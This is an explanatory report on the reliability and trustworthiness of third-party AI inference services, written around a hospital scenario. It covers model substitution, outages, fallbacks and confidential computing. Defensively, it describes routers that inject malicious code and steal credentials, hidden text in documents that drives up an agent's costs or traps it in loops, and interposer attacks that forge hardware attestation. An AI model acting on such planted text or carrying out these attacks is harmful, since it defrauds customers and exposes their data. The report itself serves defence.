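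They also mixed genuine and substitute answers to see what their test could detect. When a substitute supplied a quarter of the answers, the test caught two weak models every time but missed GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, in 96% of simulations. When Luna supplied half, the test missed it in 22%. In a further simulation with only official answers, the test raised no false alarms.

A reseller can fail the test without having swapped the model. One flagged reseller appeared to wrap each request in instructions for a coding assistant, which could have lowered its scores. Hidden instructions may also explain some unusually high token counts. For identical requests, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. On one question, the official count was 36, while three resellers reported more than 4,400. Wu and colleagues could check account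 balances at only one of the five, and it charged for the extra tokens.

### Intermediaries that alter requests and answers

Like the hospital's gateway, a router passes requests to several model providers, but it runs on someone else's server. Developers use routers to manage keys, reduce costs and switch to another model if one fails, as *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) explains. The router decrypts each request and sends it on over a new encrypted connection, so its operator can read and change every request and response.

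In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Nine routers, including one paid one, inserted malicious code into answers. Seventeen used cloud credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency using a planted key. Two routers attacked only after certain conditions were met, so a short test could easily have missed them. No model provider offered a cryptographic check that would have let customers detect altered answers.

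Wu and colleagues confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 responses from their resellers. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' result, because the studies differed in method. Liu's team bought routers on online marketplaces and collected free ones from public communities, whereas Wu's team chose services with public prices and card or PayPal payment. Wu's team also sent single harmless requests with no credentials to steal. Even so, four of its resellers returned tool calls after the researchers had switched tools off. The customer's own program should therefore refuse any tool call that the customer has not allowed.

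### Three faults at Anthropic

Output can also get worse when the company that made the model runs it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in its Claude service. In one, which began on 5 August, the company sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, at first 0.8% of them, to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread work across its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. A user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

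The second fault, caused by a faulty configuration, began on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens. New code exposed a bug in the shortcut that sometimes removed the most probable token. The bug's appearance depended on unrelated operations, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

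Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month because the first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules protected customers by limiting which conversations engineers could read, but this also made the faults harder to reproduce. Because each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, the reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

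The company says it never lowers quality because of demand. A customer could not have confirmed that from the answers, because a fault that affects a few percent of requests looks much like the occasional substitution of another model.

### What version pinning can promise

Many providers let customers pin a model, which means requesting a fixed version, often identified by a date. The provider should not deliberately replace the model under that name, so the hospital can test a new version before switching to it. But the provider may still change the serving software, processors, filters or system prompt unless it has agreed not to. Pinning would not have prevented Anthropic's faults, which arose in the systems around the model. A pinned version is also available only until the provider retires it.

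Customers can check cheaply for changes to a model if the service returns log probabilities, which show the probability the model gave each candidate for the next token. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, across 29 endpoints. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao's method. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large router, returned log probabilities. The method also detects harmless changes in software or hardware, and its results don't distinguish these from a new model.

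A customer using a closed model has no weights to use as a reference. It can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service, or the developer's current answers with its earlier ones, but a legitimate update will make the earlier answers out of date. If the developer's service has used the wrong model from the start, neither comparison will reveal it.

A provider may also recognise a test. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends familiar benchmark questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Hardware attestation or a mathematical proof could show which weights produced an answer, but only if the provider supports it.

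The hospital can make its tests harder to recognise by writing notes about invented patients and sending them at irregular times through its normal account. It also has an advantage over a customer with a closed model, because it can keep a copy of the fine-tuned weights. It can run that copy on a rented machine for a few hours, using the provider's stated number format and settings, and compare the resulting drafts with those from the hosted model.

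## What happens when an outside AI service stops?

The hospital can use its copy of the fine-tuned weights for testing, and can also run it if the inference provider stops responding. A precaution that works for an interruption of less than an hour may be useless if the interruption is permanent.

### How access ends

Faults are the most familiar cause of an outage. On 6 May 2026, errors affected Claude's website, its API (which other programs use to send it requests) and three other products. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across multiple models* (2026) records 82 minutes between the first notice and the last. Overload can look the same to users. Ookla, which owns the complaints website Downdetector, attributes Claude's frequent trouble in early 2026 to the strain of rapid growth. Attacks also interrupt service when the provider shuts down features to contain them, as Fireworks did with dataset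 uploads in October 2026.

A customer can also run out of quota or money. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it planned to include the model in subscriptions until 22 June and then require separate credits, according to puresource-news. A team that had budgeted only for subscriptions would then have had to stop using it.

Suppliers retire models, usually with some warning. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, three months after announcing the date. Insolvency may give customers less time. Builder.ai, a London company that built apps for businesses, entered insolvency proceedings in May 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash. A supplier may also choose to stop serving a particular customer. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of the Claude capacity it sold directly to the code-editor company Windsurf, with a few days' notice.

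Governments can also end access. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reports that an order reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The order was the first US export control aimed at specific AI models. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) notes, Anthropic's non-citizen employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

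The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It got a reply just before 9.58 pm Eastern time and an error a minute later. The US government lifted its export controls on the model on 30 June. According to Stanciuc (2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Access began to return on 1 July, after more than 18 days. Anthropic's older models had stayed available. A customer may also choose to stop using a service. The US Defense Department moved to drop Claude after labelling Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" (Arab News, 2026) in March.

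### How often services fail

Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises an Ookla study of 3.72 million complaints that Americans sent to Downdetector between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. The complaints were about four AI services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot) and two cloud platforms. Ookla flagged a day for a service if complaints exceeded ten times that service's median for the whole period. The four AI services had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

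nocode.tech points out that these counts of complaints do not measure uptime or the length of an outage. The method also makes a fast-growing service look worse. Claude drew almost no complaints until mid-July 2025, roughly 195 of the 471 days, which lowers its median. By March 2026 it had far more users, so a modest fault could draw more than ten times the median number of complaints. ChatGPT had only two high-disruption days in that quarter, but it had four of the five largest single days in the data, including one with about 68,000 complaints. Some of the increase is probably real, since IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) also lists failures at cloud companies and more complicated agent tasks among the causes, but the data cannot show how much.

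Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected providers' own availability figures in early September 2026 and converted them into downtime. Over the previous 90 days, OpenAI reported 99.64% availability for ChatGPT, or just under eight hours of downtime, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for Claude's website, or about 13 hours. A hospital would care more about the APIs, for which OpenAI reported 99.94%, or 78 minutes of downtime, and Anthropic reported 99.5%, or almost 11 hours. Both companies average over all models and customers, so a particular customer may have had much more or less downtime. They also write their own status pages, which often show problems only after users have complained.

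*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study by engineers inside such services, sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. The people who classified the incidents agreed closely, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Extra machines would not prevent a configuration mistake or a bug in the engine, because every machine would have the same one.

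### The outages of 3 September 2026

On Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble within a few hours of each other. The table combines the companies' status entries with their later statements. Times are in UTC.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
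| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | Fix at 15:17, incident closed at 16:55 | A routing error |

Claude had the best-documented incident. According to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's log, staff identified the cause at 13:41, 15 minutes after they began investigating. By 15:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had the problem, and a fix followed at 16:06. Earlier that day, a separate fault had affected Claude Sonnet 5 for 19 minutes. Google's Gemini may also have failed briefly. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) mentions third-party measurements of Gemini errors between about 14:45 and 15:15, but Google listed no incident.

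The number of complaints was a poor measure of each outage's severity that day. According to Notebookcheck, reports on Downdetector peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT, about 1,400 for Claude and about 1,200 for Grok, although Grok had the longest outage.

The explanations in the table come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). They do not establish a common cause, but there is reason to suspect one for Grok and Claude. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reports that Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, apologised to its "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Anthropic is such a partner. A SpaceX stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026) describes Anthropic's agreement to rent capacity at SpaceX's Colossus data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. But ITPro notes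 that Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic has not said whether the failure in Memphis caused its own.

The evidence for a link to ChatGPT is weaker. Some people suggested that users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, but OpenAI blamed a routing error. Others blamed Microsoft's cloud, but its public incident history had no entry for the relevant region that day. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* found that no company had connected its incident to another's, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence. None of the companies has since published a shared cause.

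Investigators have traced other outages to common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several services. Tauschek describes three from 2025. In June, Google Cloud copied a faulty quota setting to all its regions within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic, also lost several services because one of its storage systems depended on Google's. In October, a fault occurred in the system that gives Amazon's databases their internet addresses. It spread to other Amazon services and disrupted ChatGPT, Slack and many others. Recovery took more than 14 hours. In November, Cloudflare sent an oversized file to its whole network, which made its traffic software fail.

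### Chains and backups

If a service needs several components to work at once, its availability is lower than that of any one of them. Suppose the hospital's assistant depends on the gateway, the inference provider, the cloud company and the hospital's internet connection, each available 99.5% of the time. If they fail independently, all four work together for

0.995⁴ ≈ 0.980

of the time. The remaining 2% comes to about 174 hours a year, although each component alone would be down for only 44. Shared failures actually help here. If all four always failed at the same moments, the assistant would be down for just 44 hours.

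With backups it is the other way round. Let u be the fraction of time that each of two providers is down, and β the share of that downtime which has a common cause and so affects both. The hospital has no provider for approximately

βu + ((1 − β)u)²

of the time. The first term is the shared downtime, and the second is the chance that separate failures happen to overlap. At 99% availability, u is 0.01. With nothing shared, the result is 0.0001, or 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of the downtime is shared, it rises to 0.00108, or about 9.5 hours.

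| Arrangement, each provider available 99% of the time | Hours a year with no provider |
|---|---|
| One provider | 88 |
| Two, no shared failures | 0.9 |
| Two, a tenth of downtime shared | 9.5 |
| Three, a tenth of downtime shared by all | 8.8 |
| Two, a twentieth of downtime shared | 5.2 |

A second provider is still well worth having when some failures are shared. Adding a third with the same weakness prevents only about 40 minutes of downtime a year, while halving β, the shared portion of failures, prevents more than four hours. Nobody has good figures for β, because customers rarely know which clouds, networks and software two AI providers have in common. Even providers on separate machines may run the same inference engine, with the same bug.

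The calculation also assumes that the switch is instant. If the first provider fails twice a month and each switch takes 20 minutes, switching alone causes eight hours of downtime a year. Requests to both providers also go through the same gateway, so a gateway with 99.5% availability would add 44 hours of downtime a year that a second provider can't prevent.

These downtime calculations leave out deliberate decisions to stop a service. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted more than 430 hours, well over twice the yearly downtime of the four-part chain. Using two American providers would not remove this risk, because the same government could stop both, even though they run on separate machines.

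### Inputs that use up computation or money

An attacker can make a service slow or expensive without breaking into it. Web servers have faced floods of requests for decades, but with a language model, one request can require far more computation than another. The provider's system must process every input and output token, and in the usual design it compares each token with those before it, so computation grows faster than the length of the input. Long requests also occupy processor memory that other customers' requests need.

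Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at its release. Drafting a 500-token letter from 2,000 tokens of notes would cost 4.5 cents. A request with 100,000 tokens of padding that gets the model to write 30,000 tokens would cost $2.50, more than 50 times as much. Someone who isn't a customer could also raise the cost by hiding text in a referral that asks for a very long answer.

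Agents make this worse because they normally send the whole history of a task back to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, n steps use 2,000 × n(n + 1)/2 input tokens. At the same price, ten steps cost $1.10 and a hundred cost $101, though a provider that reuses earlier calculations may charge less. Someone can run up a large bill with very little text if they can trap an agent in a loop, for example with a document that keeps sending it to another document.

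The basic defence is to set limits outside the model on input length, answer length, the number of steps and the time a task may take. Per-user limits should count tokens as well as requests, since a few huge requests can do as much damage as thousands of small ones. A separate key for each application lets the hospital cut off one without stopping the rest, and a spending alarm reveals a stolen key sooner. A hard cap on total spending protects the budget, but an attacker who uses it up shuts the service down for everyone, so the per-user limits should take effect well before the cap does.

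Legitimate programs can cause the same overload. If every program responds to an error by immediately retrying three times, a service that has failed completely receives four times its normal traffic just as it is recovering. Tauschek warns that automatic switching between providers could similarly overload one provider with another's customers. Programs can avoid overloading a service with retries by waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay. They can also use a circuit breaker, which is code that temporarily stops sending requests after repeated errors.

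### Changing the model changes the results

A backup service may answer promptly but still behave differently from the original. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected to the new model's manner that the company restored the old one for paying subscribers within days. The differences can be more serious in a program. Another model may refuse requests that the first accepted, format its answers in a way that the next piece of software cannot read, or misuse a tool. Even hosts of the same Kimi weights differed in how often the model made valid tool calls.

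Unlike the hospital's usual model, a general-purpose backup has not learned from the hospital's old letters, so it might leave out the list of current medicines or put a changed dose where family doctors do not expect it. The doctors who check the drafts will be used to the usual model's mistakes and may overlook new ones, so it would be sensible to mark every draft the backup writes.

The error message that Willison's script received included advice to switch to Opus 4.8. A program that followed such advice automatically would have started using an untested model on a Friday night. The hospital should choose a replacement model in advance and test it on the same invented patients it uses to test its provider, with the same instructions and tools. The hospital may need a different prompt for each model.

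### Fallbacks and their limits

*Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets three conditions for a workable fallback: it runs on different infrastructure, someone has tried it beforehand, and switching to it requires no code changes. A second provider can meet all three, but only if the customer keeps the account, credentials and capacity ready. Using one also means trusting another company with patients' notes.

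A model on the hospital's own machines protects against a provider's outage, insolvency or change of policy. Cornelißen argues that much everyday work, such as summarising, needs a far less capable model than benchmark tables suggest. According to Notebookcheck, one free model runs with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. However, the hospital would have to maintain the machine and the software, and a power cut in its building could stop the fallback along with everything else. A customer whose main model is closed cannot keep a copy of it, so the local fallback has to be a different model with different behaviour.

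Many letters can wait in a queue, which costs little and stores requests until the service returns. If 40 requests arrive each hour, a three-hour outage leaves 120 waiting. A service that can handle 60 an hour can then clear 20 of the backlog each hour, so it needs six hours to catch up. Each request should carry an identifier so that a repeated attempt does not send a patient the same letter twice. Urgent referrals should skip the queue and go to a doctor, who can write them by hand from a standard template. This works only if doctors can still reach the patient's record and still know how to write a letter without a draft.

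Many contracts entitle the customer to a service credit, a discount on a later bill, if availability falls below a stated level, but Tauschek points out that credits do not keep employees or applications working. A commitment to 99.5% availability over a 30-day month allows 3.6 hours of downtime, so the main Claude outage on 3 September, which lasted 2 hours and 50 minutes, would not have breached it on its own. The size of a credit usually depends on what the customer pays for the service, which may be much less than the interruption costs.

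He recommends rehearsals in which staff disable a provider, a cloud region or a network route, then measure how long the switch takes, how good the results are and how smoothly work returns to the original. The hospital could rehearse on a quiet afternoon by blocking the provider's address at the gateway.

A permanent exit, which the law already requires some regulated firms to plan for, needs a different rehearsal. Anthropic and SpaceX can each end their computing agreement on 90 days' notice, and a small customer may have much less time. In the rehearsal, the hospital would try to rebuild the assistant without the provider's help, using only its own copies of the weights, prompts, test cases and fine-tuning records. If someone has to log in to the provider's website to find a missing file, the hospital should copy that file now, because an insolvent provider may have switched the website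 off.

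## Can encryption and protected hardware replace trust in the supplier?

A hospital with its own copy of the weights can leave a provider, but until it does, it sends that provider patients' notes every day. It must trust the provider about who can read them and which model produces the replies. Four techniques can replace part of that trust with something the hospital can check: protected hardware, homomorphic encryption, secure multiparty computation and zero-knowledge proofs. Only protected hardware is fast enough to draft letters with a large model while a doctor waits.

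### Protected hardware and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area of a processor meant to hide its contents from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the area's memory and blocks access by the operating system and by the software that divides a cloud machine among customers. Large language models also need graphics processors, so a confidential AI service connects a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor to an Nvidia graphics processor that has a similar protected mode. The service encrypts the data that passes between them.

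A distant customer also needs a way to distinguish a protected machine from an ordinary one that pretends to be protected. Remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code it is running, provides this. The chip's maker gives each chip a secret key and certifies the matching public key. When the protected area starts, the chip computes a hash of the code it loads, known as the measurement. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns

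report = Sign(chip's secret key, [measurement, random number, K])

where K is a public key whose secret half exists only inside the protected area. The customer checks that the maker certified the chip, that the measurement is the expected one, and that the random number is the one it just sent, which rules out an old report. Only then does it encrypt its data with K. If the measured code also checks the hash of the weights, the report can show which model is answering, which statistical audits can only estimate.

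Apple uses a version of this for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the steps:

1. During manufacture, staff take high-resolution images of each server's components, then seal the server and activate a tamper switch. Several teams check it again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple then issues a certificate for keys rooted in the server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor.
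2. When the server starts, the Secure Enclave lets it run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server. The server has no remote login and no general-purpose log.
3. Apple publishes the measurement of every software release in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry without detection.
4. The user's phone checks the servers' certificates and compares their attested measurements with the log. It encrypts the request's key only for servers that pass. Apple's load balancers, which pass the request along, cannot read it.
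5. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. It also makes new disk encryption keys at every restart, so anything left on the data disk becomes unreadable.

A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and each phone encrypts its request for only a few servers. Someone who took over one server could therefore read a small share of requests but could not easily pick out a particular person's.

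Users still have to trust Apple, which designs the chips, writes the software and certifies the servers. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, points out that attestation gives users limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. The public log makes cheating riskier but doesn't rule it out. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a log entry, so a harmful release could handle requests before outsiders could inspect it, though its log entry would remain.

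When Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, it spread this trust across more companies. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel processors, Nvidia graphics processors and Google's own security chip. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so a key stolen from one vendor should not be enough to forge it.

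The hospital would have a harder job than an iPhone user, because someone has to decide which measurements to accept. A provider that updates its software every week will have a new measurement every week. A correct measurement identifies the code but, as with a signed file, doesn't show that it is harmless, so the hospital needs the source code or a trusted auditor to know what each measurement represents. The hospital's gateway would also have to check the measurements, and a malicious gateway release could skip the check or copy the notes before encrypting them.

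Protected hardware slows a model only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that an Nvidia H100 produced 4% to 8% fewer tokens per second, and the gap shrank with longer inputs and larger batches. If the machine's rent stays the same, each token costs about 4% to 9% more. The hospital might also have to pay engineers to set up the checks, and it might have fewer providers to choose from.

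Protected hardware can also keep a supplier's secrets safe. A developer can encrypt its model's weights and release the key only to a machine with the right attestation, so that a hosting company can run the model but not copy it.

### Attacks on protected hardware

In 2025, three research projects defeated these protections with a device called an interposer, which sits between a processor and its memory. The memory encryption in these servers is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer can exploit the repetition without breaking the cipher.

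According to Intel (2025), WireTap passively observed encrypted memory and built a dictionary that matched encrypted values to their contents. Battering RAM used a device that redirected memory addresses, which allowed it to read and write protected memory. Both attacks could reach the attestation keys of SGX, an older Intel technology. They worked on servers with DDR4 memory, which many newer machines do not use.

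TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extended the passive method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an estimate of about $170,000 in earlier work. The attacker needs physical access to the server and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of the core of its operating system. The company that owns the server already has both, though an outside hacker would struggle to get them.

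The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and used stolen keys to pass Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads without protection. This is worse than reading one server's memory, because anyone with the key can sign reports for machines that have no protected area. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review on a research forum, describes a forged report that received Intel's highest trust rating despite its nonsensical measurements. A customer who checked only that rating would have sent its data. Checking the measurements too would have exposed this forgery, but a forger could just as easily have copied the correct ones.

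Intel and AMD both replied that their products were never meant to withstand such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Intel did not plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on the newer chips. Intel did recommend an integrity mode on recent processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It also suggests that machine owners show customers which certified machines they control. Customers can then refuse reports from any other machine, but they have to trust the owner's physical security and staff.

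Apple's threat model includes a skilled attacker with physical access. Apple inspects the hardware and makes individual users hard to target, and in Google's data centres it also keeps a ledger of every machine in the service. These measures make an attack harder to carry out unnoticed, but they do not fix the weakness in the memory encryption.

Two attacks published in 2026 need no interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's Milan generation of server processors. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor, extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys, and could then forge reports. They reported the attack's two parts to AMD in January and April. The other attack, from researchers at the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google, lets a malicious cloud host infer data from a protected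 machine by watching its use of shared parts such as the cache. Intel replies in *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance on writing code whose memory use does not depend on secrets. The hospital would have to ask whether its provider's inference software follows that guidance.

Protected hardware therefore protects well against remote intruders and curious administrators, but poorly against a dishonest owner of the building that houses it. The intruders at Fireworks were remote, so protected hardware on the model servers could have kept people like them from reading live prompts in memory, but not from taking datasets and keys held on ordinary machines.

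### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a provider calculate with data it cannot read. Rovida (2025), in *Homomorphic encryption*, gives the basic property as

a + b = dec(enc(a) + enc(b)).

The customer encrypts a and b, the provider adds the encrypted values, and the customer decrypts the sum.

A toy version uses only whole numbers. The hospital picks a secret key, 10,007. To encrypt a number below 100, it adds a random multiple of 100 as noise, then a random multiple of the key. To decrypt, it divides by the key and keeps the last two digits of the remainder.

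| | Number | With noise | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 312 | 523 × 10,007 + 312 = 5,233,973 |
| Second | 30 | 530 | 871 × 10,007 + 530 = 8,716,627 |
| Sum | 42 | 842 | 13,950,600 |

The provider sees only the last column and adds its two entries to get 13,950,600. The hospital divides this by 10,007, gets a remainder of 842, and reads off the last two digits, 42. Numbers this small would be easy to attack, but real schemes also use noise and a key to hide the message.

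The example also shows why the method is slow. Multiplying two encrypted numbers multiplies their noise, so the noise grows much faster than it does with addition. Here the product of the noisy values is 312 × 530 = 165,360, which is larger than the key. Dividing it by the key would leave a remainder of 5,248, so the hospital would read 48 when the last two digits of 12 × 30 are 60. Real schemes use far larger numbers and, after a certain amount of multiplication, reduce the noise with a slow step called bootstrapping. "Fully" homomorphic schemes can repeat this step for as long as the calculation lasts.

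A language model mostly multiplies and adds, which suits homomorphic encryption. Its other operations, such as turning scores into probabilities, must be approximated with additions and multiplications. *THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to run BERT-base on 128 tokens. BERT-base is a 2018 model with 110 million weights that classifies text rather than writing it. A writing model produces one token at a time, so even a model of that size, at ten minutes per token, could need about three and a half days of processor time to write a 500-token letter.

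The hospital would no longer have to trust the provider to keep the notes secret, and a thief who copied the provider's disks would get only encrypted text. The hospital would still have to guard its own key and trust the mathematics behind the encryption. It would also have to trust the provider to run the right calculation, because encryption does not stop the provider from using another model. The provider could not read the results, so it would not notice if a hardware fault corrupted them. Its abuse filters could not read the prompts either.

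### Splitting data between several companies

Secure multiparty computation splits data among several servers so that none of them can read it alone. Suppose the hospital wants three companies to add 42 and 30. It works modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits, and splits each number into three shares. Two of the shares are random, and the third is chosen so that all three add up to the original number.

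| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Total modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 42 | 17 | 68 | 57 | 42 |
| Shares of 30 | 85 | 9 | 36 | 30 |
| Each server's sum | 2 | 77 | 93 | 72 |

Each server adds its two shares and returns the result, and the hospital adds the three results to get 72. Combining everything held on servers A and B would reveal nothing about the 42, because C's share could be any number from 0 to 99, and each would give a different secret. The model's owner can split the weights in the same way to keep them hidden from the servers too.

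Multiplication is harder, because the product of two sums mixes shares that sit on different servers. The servers must exchange masked messages, and a language model requires this for billions of products over many layers. Network delays then matter as much as processor speed. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) ran LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on three servers and needed about five minutes for each token. At that rate, a 500-token letter would take about 42 hours. Later systems that use graphics processors are several times faster, but still far slower than an ordinary service. The customer also pays for several sets of machines and the traffic between them.

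The privacy guarantee fails if enough of the servers combine their shares. In the toy example, all three would have to. PUMA gives each server two of the three shares to speed up multiplication, so any two servers could together recover everything. Three separate companies may also rent from the same cloud provider, which might be able to read all the shares. The hospital would have to check the companies' own suppliers before it could call the companies independent.

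PUMA also assumes that the servers follow the agreed steps, even if their operators are curious about the data. Other versions can detect a server that returns false results, but they require more computation. This check only shows that the servers performed the agreed calculation on the shares they received, so the hospital still needs a way to confirm that the shares came from the right weights.

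### Proving which model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The provider first publishes a commitment C, which fixes the weights w without disclosing them, much as a hash would. With each answer y to a prompt x, it sends a proof that it knows some w for which

Commit(w) = C and f(x; w) = y.

A company with a closed model could thus prove that it used the promised weights and still keep them secret.

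Checking a proof can take much less work than repeating the calculation, and matrix multiplication shows why. Suppose a provider reports that the product of two n × n matrices, A and B, is D. Working it out again by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications. The customer can instead choose a random list of n numbers, r, and check whether

A(Br) = Dr,

which takes only 3n². If each number in r comes from p possible values in a suitable arithmetic (whole numbers modulo a prime p), a wrong D passes with a probability of at most 1/p. For n = 4,096, the check needs about 1,400 times fewer multiplications. Proof systems for language models apply related random checks to every layer, and add cryptography so that the customer never sees the matrices.

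Producing a proof takes the provider far more computation than producing the answer alone. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) produced a proof for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in less than 25 seconds. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved a full pass through models of 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes on a graphics processor, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. One pass over a finished letter gives the model's prediction at every position, so a single proof can in principle cover the whole letter. On a processor rented for $2 an hour, that proof would cost up to 50 cents, about ten times the price of drafting a letter with Fable 5. Proofs for the leading models, which are much larger, would cost more.

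Instead of proving every answer, the provider could sign each one when it sends it and later prove a few that the customer picks at random. If it had used a cheaper model for a fifth of the letters, 20 proofs would expose the substitution with a probability of 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8%, and would take at most five hours to produce. Statistical audits can easily miss substitution on that scale.

Proofs do not hide the prompt, since the provider needs it to run the model. They also apply to a version of the model rewritten in whole-number arithmetic, which may give slightly different answers from the usual one. The customer also needs a reliable source for the commitment. If the provider committed to the wrong weights, every later proof would be valid for the wrong model. The hospital could compute the commitment from its own copy of the weights, but it could also use that copy to rerun suspicious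 letters, so proofs are more useful to customers of closed models.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

All four techniques use cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement does not name the affected algorithms or mention any of the four techniques. The companies describe no immediate threat to the public and say that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027.

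Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, was briefed on the findings and went further, advising people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common kinds of public-key cryptography (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). If he is right, protected hardware could be seriously affected, because Intel and AMD chips sign their attestation reports with elliptic-curve keys. Some zero-knowledge proofs, including zkLLM's, also depend on elliptic curves. Secret sharing does not, although the connections between the servers may. The joint statement neither confirms nor rules out any of this.

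Homomorphic encryption depends on different mathematics. *Leveled homomorphic encryption schemes for homomorphic encryption standard* explains that three of the most common schemes are based on Ring-LWE, a problem about lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the new weaknesses as unrelated to Anthropic's slightly earlier lattice results, but those earlier results do concern Ring-LWE. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, describes a quantum attack on some versions of Ring-LWE. The attack's running time grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected, roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of the algebraic structure.

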